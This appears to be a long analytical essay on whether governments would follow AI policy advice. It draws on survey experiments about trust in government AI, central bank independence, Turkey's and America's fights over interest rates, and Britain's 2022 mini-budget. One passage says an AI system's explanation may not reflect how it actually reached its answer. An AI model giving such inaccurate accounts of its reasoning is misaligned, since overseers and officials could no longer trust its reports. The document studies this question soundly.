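These surveys give respondents little detail about what the AI would do. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) gave 1,198 people in the UK much more. Each person read three descriptions of how a government might work, one each on tax returns, welfare claims and bail. After each description, they answered questions about government in their country.

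Every description came in five versions, and each person read one chosen at random. The first described human officials who were slow or inconsistent. The second described an AI system and its benefits, such as checking tax returns in seconds or cutting the wait for a welfare decision from weeks to days.

The other three versions repeated these benefits and then added a problem:

- The government could no longer reverse its reliance on the AI, because it had dismissed the staff who understood the work or because judges had stopped thinking for themselves.
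- People could hardly contest the AI's decisions. In the tax version, officials approved most of them without review, and the AI also handled the first appeal.
- Nobody could assess how the AI reached its decisions, and its developer kept the details secret.

| Version | Trust in government (1–7) | Feeling of lost control (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
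| AI with benefits, hard to reverse | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, hard to contest | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, hard to assess | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The benefits alone raised trust by half a point, about a third of a standard deviation, but also made people feel less in control. Any of the three problems more than wiped out that gain, leaving trust about half a point lower than with human officials, and increased the feeling of lost control by more than a point.

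Of the people who read about human officials, 45% wanted the state to use more AI. Only 23% of those who read about AI's benefits did, perhaps because that description already gave them what they wanted. Of those who read about one of AI's problems, 66% to 71% wanted the state to use less.

Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which a government adopts AI, services improve, trust rises, and the government extends AI to more of its work. People then discover they can't understand the system, challenge it or manage without it, and they turn against it. By then the government may have nobody left who can do the work. In a separate test with 301 people, even those who read only about the benefits were more inclined to agree that their government could no longer function without AI.

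The experiment tests only part of this account. Each person answered everything in a few minutes, so nobody lived through years of better service followed by growing dependence. The three problem versions also went beyond warning of risks. In the tax example, the AI had already made errors that the remaining staff couldn't trace, and another version called the result a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". No version described human officials who kept their rules secret or made appeals nearly impossible. People would probably have trusted those officials less too, so some of the fall in trust may be a reaction to bad government rather than to AI.

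The effects were less consistent for welfare claims than Wuttke and colleagues' summary suggests. For these claims, the problems of reversing and contesting decisions had no statistically clear effect on trust, and the benefits had no statistically clear effect on the feeling of lost control.

Still, this is one of the few studies in which people heard that AI had produced better results, and they gave the government some credit. But those results were faster refunds and welfare payments, which almost everybody wants. The finance minister's tax reform would be unpopular from the start, and voters who feel that nobody they elected is in control may be less patient with her.

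### Does disapproval cost leaders support?

People can dislike a use of AI and go along with it anyway. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,800 people each in the United States and the UK. Participants imagined being invited to talk with either a human or an AI chatbot from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. In both countries, they rated contact through the chatbot almost 0.6 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale. They also rated the organisation behind the campaign about half a point lower when it used the chatbot. But they were just as willing to talk to the chatbot as to the human.

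The experiment makes it plausible that voters would think less of a leader for using AI, but we can't use it to estimate how much less, because it studied political outreach rather than policy advice. In outreach, a chatbot replaces a person the voter might have met, while a minister's AI adviser works out of the voter's sight.

A second set of studies looked at established parties. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) examined whether voters penalize parties whose candidates use AI to deceive them. In June 2024, they gave some of 4,451 Americans information about such deception by either Democratic or Republican candidates. Democrats and Republicans disapproved even when their own side was responsible, but they didn't rate their party any lower. Independents didn't rate the party involved any lower either.

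In a related experiment, reading about deceptive campaigns increased support for a complete halt to AI development from 29% to 38%, but people did not hold the use of AI against the parties.

The two results may differ because people in the outreach study knew the organisation only from a short description, whereas most Americans made up their minds about the two main parties long ago. Because the finance minister belongs to a party, the second study may be the better guide to her position. A new candidate without loyal supporters could suffer more. Jungherr and colleagues also caution that voters might react differently in countries less polarised than the United States.

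If voters forgive a party for deceiving them with AI, they may also forgive a minister for taking an AI's advice. Public distrust would then discourage ministers from deferring to AI less than one would expect from the surveys, and ministers would have less electoral reason to override good advice.

Voters might instead punish leaders who override AI. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) examined the worry that officials will follow algorithms because they fear punishment for departing from them. They ran two experiments about judges with three representative American samples and found no support for the blame they had predicted. But in the study of doctors discussed earlier, rejecting an AI's standard recommendation increased liability. It is hard to say which result would apply to ministers, whose decisions divide voters much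 more than medical treatment does.

A minister who follows bad AI advice probably can't shift the blame to the AI. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* describes an experiment in which 2,483 people in the Netherlands held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person.

### Why the answers may be poor guides to votes

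Rejecting AI advice in a survey has no consequences for the respondent, but voters who remove a minister for following good advice may end up with fewer jobs or higher taxes. Survey respondents also tend to answer without knowing how well the AI performs. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) describe a mild form of aversion in which people prefer human decision-makers in the abstract, without clear evidence about who does better. Voters might abandon that preference if they saw that a neighbouring country whose government followed its AI's advice was richer.

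People also behave differently when they have a task to complete. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which ordinary people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks, which included numerical estimates and forecasts, had correct answers. A voter deciding whether poor households should pay more for heating is not looking for a correct answer in the same sense, so she may be less willing to rely on an algorithm.

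Even a real change in attitudes may not change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to influence 14,779 people. The models changed people's behaviour, for example by getting them to sign real petitions, but there was no sign that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour. Although these experiments were about persuasion by AI, not politicians who use it, they are a reason to be cautious about predicting votes from a half-point change on a trust scale.

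Voters also can't punish leaders for relying on AI if they don't know about it. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* gives the example of an official who asks a chatbot to summarise a complicated policy area. The chatbot affects what the official reads, but the final policy may not show this. Unbias the News' *Is AI becoming democracy's little helper?* calls for legislators to be more open about their use of AI, and describes a bill that ChatGPT drafted in full for a Brazilian councillor in 2023.

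Campaigns already commonly use AI behind the scenes. In AAPC's *2026 Member Survey* (2026), 57% of the American political consultants surveyed said they used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier. Consultants who worked for Republicans used it more than those who worked for Democrats, but daily use rose by about 20 percentage points in both groups.

Distrust gives leaders a reason to hide their reliance on AI. Suppose a minister would lose five points of support by relying on AI openly and ten if she were caught doing so secretly. She would then lose less support on average by keeping it secret, as long as the chance of being caught is below 50%. These numbers are invented, and no survey has measured either loss.

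### A study that would settle it

To find out whether voters would punish a leader for overriding AI advice, researchers need to have voters choose between leaders. A conjoint experiment does this by showing people pairs of profiles with randomly varied features, which reveals how much each feature affects their choice. Pickering and colleagues cite a British conjoint experiment by Horvath and others, in which people gave more support to AI-based public services that were accurate and transparent and allowed appeals. No published conjoint experiment appears to vary how candidates treat AI advice.

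In such an experiment, voters would choose between two leaders seeking re-election. Each leader would have followed an AI's recommendation on a major reform, overridden it, or decided without consulting an AI. The leaders' profiles would also vary in party, the popularity of the reform, and whether unemployment ended up higher or lower than in neighbouring countries.

The survey has to include leaders who never consulted an AI, so that they can be compared with leaders who overrode one and got equally poor results. If voters rate both groups the same, they are punishing only the results. If they rate the leaders who overrode the AI lower, they are also punishing the decision to override it.

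The experiment could also measure how much better the results must be to make up for voters' dislike of AI. Let c be the share of the vote that a leader loses by deferring to AI, r the share she gains for each percentage point by which unemployment falls, and q, as before, the probability that voters learn the results in time. To break even, she needs to reduce unemployment by

c / (r × q).

In an illustrative case, a leader loses 4% of the vote by deferring to AI advice and gains 2% for each point that unemployment falls. If voters are certain to learn the results, unemployment must fall two points for her to break even. If they have only a 25% chance of learning them, it must fall eight points, far more than a tax reform could deliver.

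The study would have to be large. The experiment on deceptive campaigns had about 500 people in each group, which was reasonable for ratings of parties. Groups of that size would reliably detect a difference in votes in a close race only if it were about nine percentage points or more. Detecting a three-point difference, which could decide many elections, would take about 4,400 choices for each version. Researchers could collect that many choices from fewer people by asking each person to make several.

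Even then, the choices would be imaginary. A stronger test would involve mayors who agree to publish an AI's recommendation before making a major decision. Shortly before the next election, researchers would send accurate leaflets to randomly chosen neighbourhoods, explaining what the AI recommended, what the mayor did and how it turned out. They could compare each mayor's vote share in those neighbourhoods with her share elsewhere. The main difficulty would be finding enough mayors, since those who most feared the voters' reaction would be the least likely to take part.

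## Historical record: why governments handed interest rates to central banks

Elected governments have already given unelected experts control of interest rates, one of their most useful economic powers. The political scientist Sylvia Maxfield counted at least thirty countries that passed laws between 1990 and 1995 making their central banks more independent of politicians in setting rates. These governments gave up the power to make borrowing cheaper before an election, which helps any government. If competition pushed them to do this, it might also push governments to follow AI advice, but if they had other reasons, the case is much weaker evidence for that.

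### How a government can gain by giving up a power

The usual explanation comes from *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983). In the model, the government dislikes inflation but gains when inflation is higher than people expected. Workers have already agreed their wages, so higher prices make it profitable for firms to hire more of them. Surprise inflation also shrinks the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon estimated that one extra percentage point would have saved the US government about $10 billion in 1981.

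Let π be inflation, e the inflation people expected, and b the value the government puts on each point of surprise. In the simplest version, the government tries to minimise

cost = ½π² − b(π − e).

People form their expectations before the government acts, so it takes expected inflation, e, as given. A small increase in inflation then does π of harm and b of good per point, so the government raises inflation until π = b. People can work this out in advance, so they expect inflation of b. Because nobody is surprised, output and employment are no higher than they would have been with stable prices, and the country has inflation without any benefit. Economists call this the inflation bias.

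If b is 4, the possible outcomes are:

| Situation | Inflation | Expected inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trust a promise of no inflation and the government breaks it | 4% | 0% | −8 |
| A binding rule keeps inflation at zero | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The government chooses freely and people know it | 4% | 4% | 8 |

Promising zero inflation doesn't help, because if people believed the promise, the government would do best to break it. Better advice wouldn't help either, because the government in this model is already well informed and wants what its citizens want. If the finance minister asked an AI system each year which inflation rate would be best for that year, it would correctly answer 4% whatever people expected, but she would do better only if she couldn't act on that answer.

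Fear of losing the public's trust can do some of the work of a binding rule. Suppose people believe a promise to hold inflation at r until the government breaks it, and then expect b for a year. Breaking the promise gains the government ½(b − r)² now and costs it ½q(b² − r²) next year, where q is how much it values next year relative to this one. The lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is therefore

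r = b(1 − q) / (1 + q).

With b (the benefit from surprise inflation) at 4, a government that gives next year 90% of the weight it gives this year (q = 0.9) can credibly promise inflation as low as about 0.2%. With q at 0.5, it can't credibly promise anything below 1.3%. A minister who expects to lose the next election may care very little about the year after it, which puts q near zero and inflation back near 4%.

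*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If she weighs inflation four times as heavily as the public, she chooses inflation of b/4, or 1% in the example. But she does too little for employment when something like an oil shock hits the economy, so employment varies more. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite extra weight.

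The economist Lars Svensson argued in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* that a suitable inflation target could control inflation without the extra swings in employment. In the example, a bank told to aim for −4% inflation would end up at zero. The result holds only if unemployment does not persist from one period to the next. No country has adopted such an odd target, but many now give their central banks a numerical one.

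The economist Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation only moves the problem, because a government tempted to inflate is also tempted to dismiss a central banker who refuses to. Independence helps only if dismissing her is difficult or would hurt the government. Recent events in Turkey and the United States have tested whether that is the case.

### Why independence spread

The simplest explanation for the reforms of the 1990s is that independent central banks did better. In the best-known study, published in 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers scored central banks in 16 industrial countries for independence, from 1 to 4, and compared the scores with inflation from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland both scored 4 and averaged about 3% inflation. New Zealand scored 1 and Spain 1.5, and both averaged about 8%. Across all 16 countries, each extra point of independence was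 associated with about 1.6 percentage points less inflation. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relationship with independence, so countries did not appear to sacrifice either for low inflation.

Adam Posen argued that Germany and Switzerland may have had both low inflation and independent central banks because powerful groups there, especially in finance, opposed inflation. Copying the law without that support might achieve little. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti had already cast doubt on the law's effect in 1992, in a study of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. In developing countries, they found no clear link between inflation and a central bank's legal independence, but they did find one between inflation and how often governments replaced its governor.

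Later data support a more limited claim. Cristina Bodea and Raymond Hicks studied 78 countries from 1973 to 2008 and found that legal independence restrained the growth of the money supply in democracies, where opposition parties and the press can expose a government that interferes. When most governments adopted independence, they were relying on a theory and a correlation among rich countries, and many still have no proof that the new arrangement was better.

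In *Gatekeepers of Growth* (1997), Maxfield compared Thailand, Mexico, South Korea and Brazil, and argued that politicians who needed foreign capital made their central banks independent to show investors that they were creditworthy. Simone Polillo and Mauro Guillén tested a broader version of this argument on 71 countries between 1990 and 2000. They reported that central banks became more independent as their countries became more exposed to foreign trade, investment and loans from international bodies. They also found signs that governments followed the example of both their close trading partners and countries that competed with them in trade. In a second study, Bodea and Hicks reported that independence spread among countries competing for capital, and that it brought in foreign investment and lowered borrowing costs.

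Some of the pressure came from lenders who could specify the reform they wanted. Romelli (2021), in *The political economy of reforms in central bank design*, tracked laws in 155 countries from 1972 to 2017 and found that a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in difficulty, made reform more likely. Such lenders can compel a government more directly than investors can by selling bonds. If one of them required a borrower to follow an AI system's budget forecasts, a finance minister who needed the loan could hardly refuse.

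But Romelli's results do not fit the idea that market pressure forced governments to make central banks independent. According to a summary by the journal Economic Policy, greater independence tended to follow high inflation but not banking, currency or government-debt crises, when investors have most power over a government. External pressure and inflation also mattered more in developing countries, while reform in advanced ones depended more on domestic conditions such as economic growth and changes of cabinet. Britain's new Labour government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997, five days after winning an election, although no crisis required it.

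Kathleen McNamara argued in *Rational Fictions* (2002) that governments made central banks independent largely because doing so looked modern and responsible. She thought the evidence of economic benefits was too weak to explain so much enthusiasm. Romelli's finding that countries came to resemble others in their region fits this account, but competition could also explain it, since neighbours are often rivals. European countries that wanted to join the euro also had a simpler reason, since membership required a legally independent central bank.

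Governments handed interest rates to central banks mostly because other governments had done so, a lender required it or they expected investors to reward them. Almost none of the evidence involves selection, since governments that kept control of interest rates did not disappear. No study cleanly separates these explanations.

### Turkey takes the power back

In March 2021, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed the governor of Turkey's central bank, Naci Ağbal, two days after the bank raised its main interest rate to 19%. Erdoğan maintained, contrary to standard advice, that high interest rates cause inflation. Under a new governor, the bank cut the rate to 14% between September and December, although inflation was already near 20%.

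Savings in lira were now losing value every month, so many people bought dollars. A dollar cost about 8.3 lira at the start of September and briefly more than 18 on 20 December. That evening Erdoğan announced that the state would compensate savers who kept their deposits in lira if the currency fell further, and the dollar fell back to about 13 lira by the end of the year. But imports had become much more expensive, and energy prices rose worldwide after Russia invaded Ukraine. Official annual inflation peaked at 85.5% in October 2022. The bank kept cutting its interest rate, which was down to 8.5% by February 2023.

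Erdoğan won re-election in May 2023 with 52% of the second-round vote. Inflation had fallen to about 40% by then, and he had raised the minimum wage and allowed more than two million people to retire early. International observers also said that biased media coverage and other advantages had helped him. His win shows that a leader can override standard advice, preside over 85% inflation and stay in office, though we can't tell from it how voters would have judged him in a fairer contest.

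Within weeks of winning re-election in May 2023, Turkey's President Erdoğan accepted the advice he had rejected, which was to raise interest rates. He appointed Mehmet Şimşek, whom foreign investors trusted, as finance minister. The central bank raised its rate to 15% in June and to 50% by the following March. It could not have supported the lira for much longer under the old policy, because its net foreign reserves had fallen below zero shortly before the election's second round.

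The market channel therefore worked, but slowly. About 21 months passed between the first cut and the reversal, ordinary savers and shoppers bore most of the cost, and Erdoğan was able to wait until after the election. Voters punished his party later, in March 2024, when it came second in nationwide local elections for the first time. Inflation was close to 70%, although he had been following orthodox advice for nine months by then. Voters may have been angry about inflation that the old policy had helped to cause, or about the pain of bringing it down. Either way, the government did worse at the polls after following the advice than after ignoring it, so another leader could easily draw the wrong conclusion that ignoring advice is politically safer.

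### The dispute over the Federal Reserve

President Donald Trump has tried to gain more influence over interest rates without changing the law that governs the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. On 16 July 2025, reports emerged that he might fire its chair, Jerome Powell, and he denied them about an hour later. The S&P 500 share index fell 0.6% on the reports, according to Fortune (2025), and then recovered.

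Government bonds gave a clearer signal. Morningstar's *Will Trump Really Fire Powell?* reports that the interest rate on two-year debt fell from 3.97% to 3.87% that day, while the rate on thirty-year debt rose from 4.97% to 5.08%. Investors apparently expected a more obedient bank to cut rates soon and allow more inflation later, much as Barro and Gordon's model suggests. But the higher thirty-year rate would cost the government little, an extra $110 million a year for each $100 billion of new thirty-year borrowing.

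In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. Janet Yellen, a former chair, called this "profoundly dangerous", but *How much do investors really care about Fed independence?* describes a muted market response. Fortune (2025) reported that Paul Donovan, an economist at UBS, thought investors might be relying on other checks. For example, the Senate has to confirm any new governor, and the heads of regional reserve banks also vote on interest rates.

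The Justice Department then opened a criminal investigation into Powell in January 2026, over the cost of renovating the bank's buildings. Long-term interest rates rose and the dollar fell. Econbrowser's *Bond Yields and Dollar and Odds on Powell* (2026) shows that bettors on Kalshi raised the probability of his early removal from 8% to 16.5%, then lowered it when some Republican senators objected. Some analysts thought the investigation had made rate cuts less likely, because Powell and his colleagues would want to prove that threats didn't sway them, according to Fortune (2026). The department dropped the case after a Republican senator threatened to block Trump's choice to succeed Powell, according to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026).

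Investors may have stayed fairly calm because they care less about independence than economists do, or because they expected senators and judges to stop the president. If they were counting on senators and judges, the markets did little to protect the bank, because investors who are confident that a president will back down have no reason to sell, and without a sell-off he has less reason to back down.

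In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on 29 June 2026, five of the nine Supreme Court justices let Cook keep her job while her case continues. They held that a president can remove a governor only for a substantial cause, that courts can review his decision, and that the governor must have notice and a chance to respond. The majority also reasoned that if any alleged misstep could be a pretext for dismissal, governors would vote with that threat in mind. The same kind of anticipation that could make ministers follow an AI would then make experts follow a politician.

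On the same day, the court overruled a 1935 precedent and allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of most other independent agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The Associated Press' *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means* (2026) quotes Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia University, as saying that being the only such exception had weakened the central bank. The justices based the exception on a tradition of independent national banks that goes back to 1791, and a new agency that followed an AI's advice in setting taxes would have no such history to rely on.

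Trump is still trying to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook. In October he opened a White House inquiry into her (The Straits Times, *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*). Her lawyer says Cook won't attend the hearing, now set for 14 December, unless the process changes (Talking Points Memo, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*, 2026).

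So far the Federal Reserve has not given Trump the low rates he wants. It raised its main rate to about 3.9% in September 2026, the first increase in three years, under Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had chosen to replace Powell. In early December investors expected another increase within a week, according to WSOC-TV's *Trump says Federal Reserve chair Warsh reached out to praise economic growth*. Powell has stayed on as an ordinary governor, so Trump cannot fill his seat.

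Robin Brooks, an economist at the Brookings Institution, suspects that the Federal Reserve is now less independent than it looks. According to Collection Industry News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh is actually managing U.S. debt costs not inflation*, he argues that Warsh is mainly trying to keep the government's long-term borrowing costs manageable, under an unstated understanding with the Treasury. If he is right, the Fed still votes on interest rates, but the size of the public debt determines the result. But Brooks infers this from the timing of decisions and the vagueness of Warsh's statements. He had defended Warsh in August, and in *Why Is Kevin Warsh Getting So Much Grief?* (Brooks, 2026) he saw little economic reason to raise rates at all.

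American voters have not reliably protected central banks either. President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank of the United States in 1832 and easily won re-election. The Supreme Court's opinion links the financial panics that followed to his campaign against the bank, though economic historians dispute how much he was to blame for the first, in 1837. Congress did not create another central bank until 1913, when voters could no longer punish Jackson.

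Voters seem to punish inflation, whoever causes it. The Business Times opinion article *Time for Warsh to be himself* says US inflation has been above the Federal Reserve's 2% target for 67 months in a row, and that rising prices led to an "affordability" revolt in the November 2026 congressional elections. The politicians on the ballot did not set interest rates, so handing a decision to someone else may not spare a government the blame.

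### What a central bank has that an AI adviser lacks

A central bank's task is unusually easy to write into law because most parties want low inflation and statisticians measure it every month. Parties agree much less about what a tax on food and heating should achieve. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, suggested in 1997 that an independent body might also handle parts of tax policy. Governments have not taken up the idea. Dozens have instead created fiscal councils, which are closer to an AI adviser than central banks are because they publish forecasts and criticise budgets but set no taxes.

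Independence also depends on people who are hard to remove. Cook's term runs until 2038, and the attempt to dismiss her has already taken more than a year. In Barro and Gordon's model, that difficulty makes a promise of low inflation believable. A minister could replace her AI system in an afternoon, or rewrite its instructions until it recommended what she wanted, so investors would have little reason to treat its recommendations as a commitment. A law could make the system harder to replace, but then nobody could quickly remove a bad one. Courts and legislators can question a governor about her decisions, but with an AI system they would have to question the people who built or chose it.

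Central banks usually explain their decisions. The Bank of England uses machine learning in some of its analysis, but nine named people vote on interest rates, and the bank publishes the minutes. Central banks can also start to explain less. Kelty reports in *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* that Fed chair Warsh is saying less than his predecessors about future policy and will cut the number of meetings with a vote on rates to six a year from 2028. An AI system can give as much explanation as people ask for, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

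The largest difference is that governments gave central banks a power, while an AI adviser only makes recommendations. An independent bank's interest rate increase takes effect unless somebody stops it, but a minister can refuse an AI's tax proposal by doing nothing. Most of the pressure that protects central banks, from court cases to falling currencies, arises when a politician visibly interferes, so a minister who quietly ignores a recommendation may not face any.

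Canada has an arrangement between the two. Since 1967 its finance minister has had the legal power to overrule the central bank, but only by stating in a written, public order exactly what the bank must do and for how long. No minister has ever done so, partly because the governor would probably resign and investors would be alarmed. The bank's decisions are therefore very nearly compulsory in practice. Ministers still have some power, because the government and the bank jointly set the inflation target and review it every five years. If a country adopted the same rule for AI advice, so that recommendations took effect unless a minister publicly overruled them, refusing them would become much harder, even if the advice was no better.

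## Cross-country evidence: do capital markets force governments into the same policies?

Some governments made their central banks independent partly to attract foreign capital. In *The Lexus and the Olive Tree* (1999), the American journalist Thomas Friedman argued that investors wanted far more than that, and that any government that wanted growth had to adopt one particular set of policies, which he called the golden straitjacket. If he was right, markets have already made one kind of economic advice effectively compulsory, and they might do the same for an AI system's advice.

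### The golden straitjacket and the trilemma

Friedman's list required a government to keep inflation low and its budget close to balance, shrink its bureaucracy, cut tariffs, sell state-owned industries, free its capital markets, let foreigners buy domestic companies, and open pensions to private competition. Investors could pull their money out of any country that departed from the list. In a country that complied, he wrote, "your economy grows and your politics shrinks". Parties could still compete, but voters would be choosing between policies as similar as Pepsi and Coke.

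Rodrik (2000), in *How Far Will International Economic Integration Go?*, treated the straitjacket as one of three possible outcomes. He argued that a country can have at most two of three things: complete economic integration with the rest of the world, a nation state that makes its own laws, and mass politics, in which everyone can vote and institutions respond to organised groups. Differences in national law and tax raise the cost of trading and investing across borders, so complete integration requires governments to remove them. One way to do this is through a world government that answers to voters everywhere. Another is for each state to keep its own laws but write them to suit investors, which is Friedman's straitjacket. The third outcome is less integration, which countries accepted for decades after the Second World War, when they cut tariffs but restricted capital flows.

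Rodrik thought Friedman was "on to something" but called it debatable whether the straitjacket described the actual world. Integration was far from complete. Investors still kept more money at home than they would if they spread their risks sensibly, and a country's investment still depended heavily on its own savings. He also pointed out that western Europe had built its welfare states, and China had grown very fast, without following the list. He expected voters to choose global government over giving up their influence in the course of a century, though he thought the straitjacket or a return to protectionism was more likely in the first twenty years. In his 2011 book *The Globalization Paradox*, he argued that countries should limit integration instead.

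The Crooked Timber blog post *Rodrik's trilemma and the OBR* objects to looser versions of the trilemma, because a country can plainly hold regular elections, keep its legal sovereignty and trade freely at the same time. The 2000 version avoids this objection by requiring that institutions respond to voters. A finance minister in the straitjacket would still have the legal power to set taxes, but almost no real control over them.

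*The Political-Economy Trilemma* tested the trilemma on 139 countries from 1975 to 2016, using separate indexes for globalisation, national sovereignty and democracy. If the trilemma holds, a country that scores higher on one index should score lower on the others. Developing countries showed this pattern across all three, but industrialised countries showed a trade-off only between globalisation and national sovereignty. This doesn't fit Friedman's view that rich democracies were giving up political choice in return for open markets. But most industrialised countries score high on any index of democracy, so this test could easily miss a loss of voters' influence that left elections intact.

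### What lenders look at

In the late 1990s, the political scientist Layna Mosley tested Friedman's claim by interviewing fund managers in Europe's financial centres about how they chose which governments to lend to. She also compared the interest rates that rich democracies paid in the 1980s and 1990s with the policies they followed. She published the results in an article, *Room to Move* (2000), and a book, *Global Capital and National Governments* (2003).

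Mosley described the pressure on rich countries as strong but narrow. When the managers looked at these countries, they focused on a few overall figures, mainly inflation and the government's deficit, and paid little attention to how the government raised money or what it spent it on. The statistical results were consistent with the interviews: higher inflation and larger deficits went with higher interest rates, while the make-up of policy mattered much less.

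Managers looked at poorer countries more closely. A rich country was very unlikely to default, so its labour laws or health spending gave lenders almost no information about whether it would repay. In a country that might default, such details could be a warning, and managers also watched elections and the kind of spending the government favoured. In a later study with Sarah Brooks and Raphael Cunha (2015), Mosley found that investors also judged a government by its peers, so a country's borrowing costs moved with those of others in the same region or with similar credit ratings. The government of a poor country might therefore follow good advice and still pay more to borrow because its neighbours had not followed it.

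Mosley's interviews are nearly thirty years old, and fund managers may not describe their own decisions accurately. But her account fits recent statements by investors. In Investment Week's *Partner Insight*, a sponsored article about Britain's October 2026 Budget, an investment firm advises readers to watch next year's deficit and the amount of debt the government will sell. The firm contrasts France, where the deficit is above 5% of national income and markets react to every political crisis, with Spain, where the deficit is between 2% and 3% and investors are much less worried about an approaching election.

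Lenders may charge the government more interest if the finance minister keeps the reduced tax rate on food and heating and borrows to cover the shortfall. Most of them will not care if she covers it with a property tax instead, even if her AI system was right that ending the reduced rate would have created more jobs.

### Company taxes and welfare spending

Firms that can move abroad have different interests from lenders, and they do seem to have pushed governments toward the same policy, lower taxes on profits. The world's average tax rate on company profits fell from about 40% in 1980 to under 25% in the early 2020s. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano (2008) studied 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999 and estimated that when other countries cut their rates by one percentage point, a government cut its own by about two-thirds of a point. They found this response only among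 countries that let capital move freely, which suggests that governments were competing for firms and not just imitating each other.

Rich countries' revenue from company taxes held up as a share of national income even as tax rates fell, partly because governments removed exemptions as they cut rates and partly because profits grew. So governments moved toward similar rates, which firms can easily compare across countries, but kept much of the revenue.

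Governments have also tried to stop competing. In 2021 more than 130 of them agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15% for large multinational companies, but in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups from the agreement's main provisions. This is mixed evidence on the fifth condition, that rivals cannot agree to hold back, because they did agree but the strongest of them then negotiated an exemption.

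Public social spending in rich countries rose from about 15% of national income in 1980 to about 21% in recent years, rather than converging on the small state that Friedman described. France spends more than 30% and the United States around 20%, although both have been open to foreign capital for decades. In a 1998 study of more than 100 countries, Rodrik found that those more exposed to trade tended to have larger governments, perhaps because voters wanted protection from foreign shocks.

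Duane Swank examined rich democracies from the mid-1960s to the mid-1990s and found that freer capital did not lead to general cuts in welfare. The effect depended on domestic institutions. Countries with universal benefits and strong unions mostly kept their programmes, while countries with smaller, means-tested systems were more likely to cut. Poorer countries had less protection. Nita Rudra (2002) studied 53 developing countries from 1972 to 1995 and found that globalisation was associated with lower welfare spending in those with many low-skilled workers, who are hard to organise. Philipp Heimberger's 2021 review of dozens of later studies found no general tendency for globalisation to shrink government spending.

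These studies cover decades and average over many countries, so they can't show how markets react when a single government rejects expert advice. The best recent example comes from Britain.

### Britain's mini-budget, day by day

Liz Truss became prime minister on 6 September 2022 and made Kwasi Kwarteng her finance minister. On his first day he received a draft forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official budget watchdog. Hughes (2023), a letter from the OBR's chair, made the forecast public after the Information Commissioner ordered its release. The forecast predicted a year-long recession and inflation of more than 13%. By its calculations, at the latest market prices, the government had only £8.8 billion to spare before it broke its main rule on debt.

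The OBR offered to update the forecast and publish it alongside any new budget measures. The Treasury rejected the offer and refused to publish the draft, as the BBC's *Treasury refuses to publish UK economic forecast* reported a few days before Kwarteng's announcement. Truss later said there had not been time. Kwarteng announced £45 billion of tax cuts without explaining how he would pay for them. Investors expected some of these cuts, because Truss had promised them during her campaign for the party leadership, but they did not expect him to abolish the top rate of income tax.

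British government bonds are called gilts. Their yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, so when prices fall, yields rise, and the government must pay more on new debt. Cunliffe (2022), a letter to Parliament from a deputy governor of the Bank of England, gives the movements in long-term gilts:

| Date in 2022 | Event | Change in yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 22 September | The Bank announces its interest rate decision | up about 0.2 |
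| Friday 23 September | Kwarteng announces the tax cuts | up 0.3 |
| Monday 26 September | First trading since Kwarteng hinted at more cuts | up about 0.5 |
| Tuesday 27 September | Pension funds warn that they will have to sell | down 0.2, then up 0.67 by evening |
| Wednesday 28 September | The Bank starts to buy gilts | down more than 1 |

The last three rows are for 30-year gilts. Until that week, their largest one-day rise since at least 2000 had been 0.29 points.

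Much of Tuesday's rise came from pension funds, which had borrowed to buy gilts. In a simplified version of Cunliffe's example, a fund puts in a stake of £50, borrows another £50 and buys £100 of gilts. If gilt prices fall by 30%, it holds £70 of gilts against a debt of £50. Its stake has shrunk to £20, and its gilts are now worth three and a half times its stake, up from twice. To restore the original ratio, it must either find new money or sell £30 of gilts, more than 40% of what it has left. When many funds sell at once, prices fall further and they all have to sell again.

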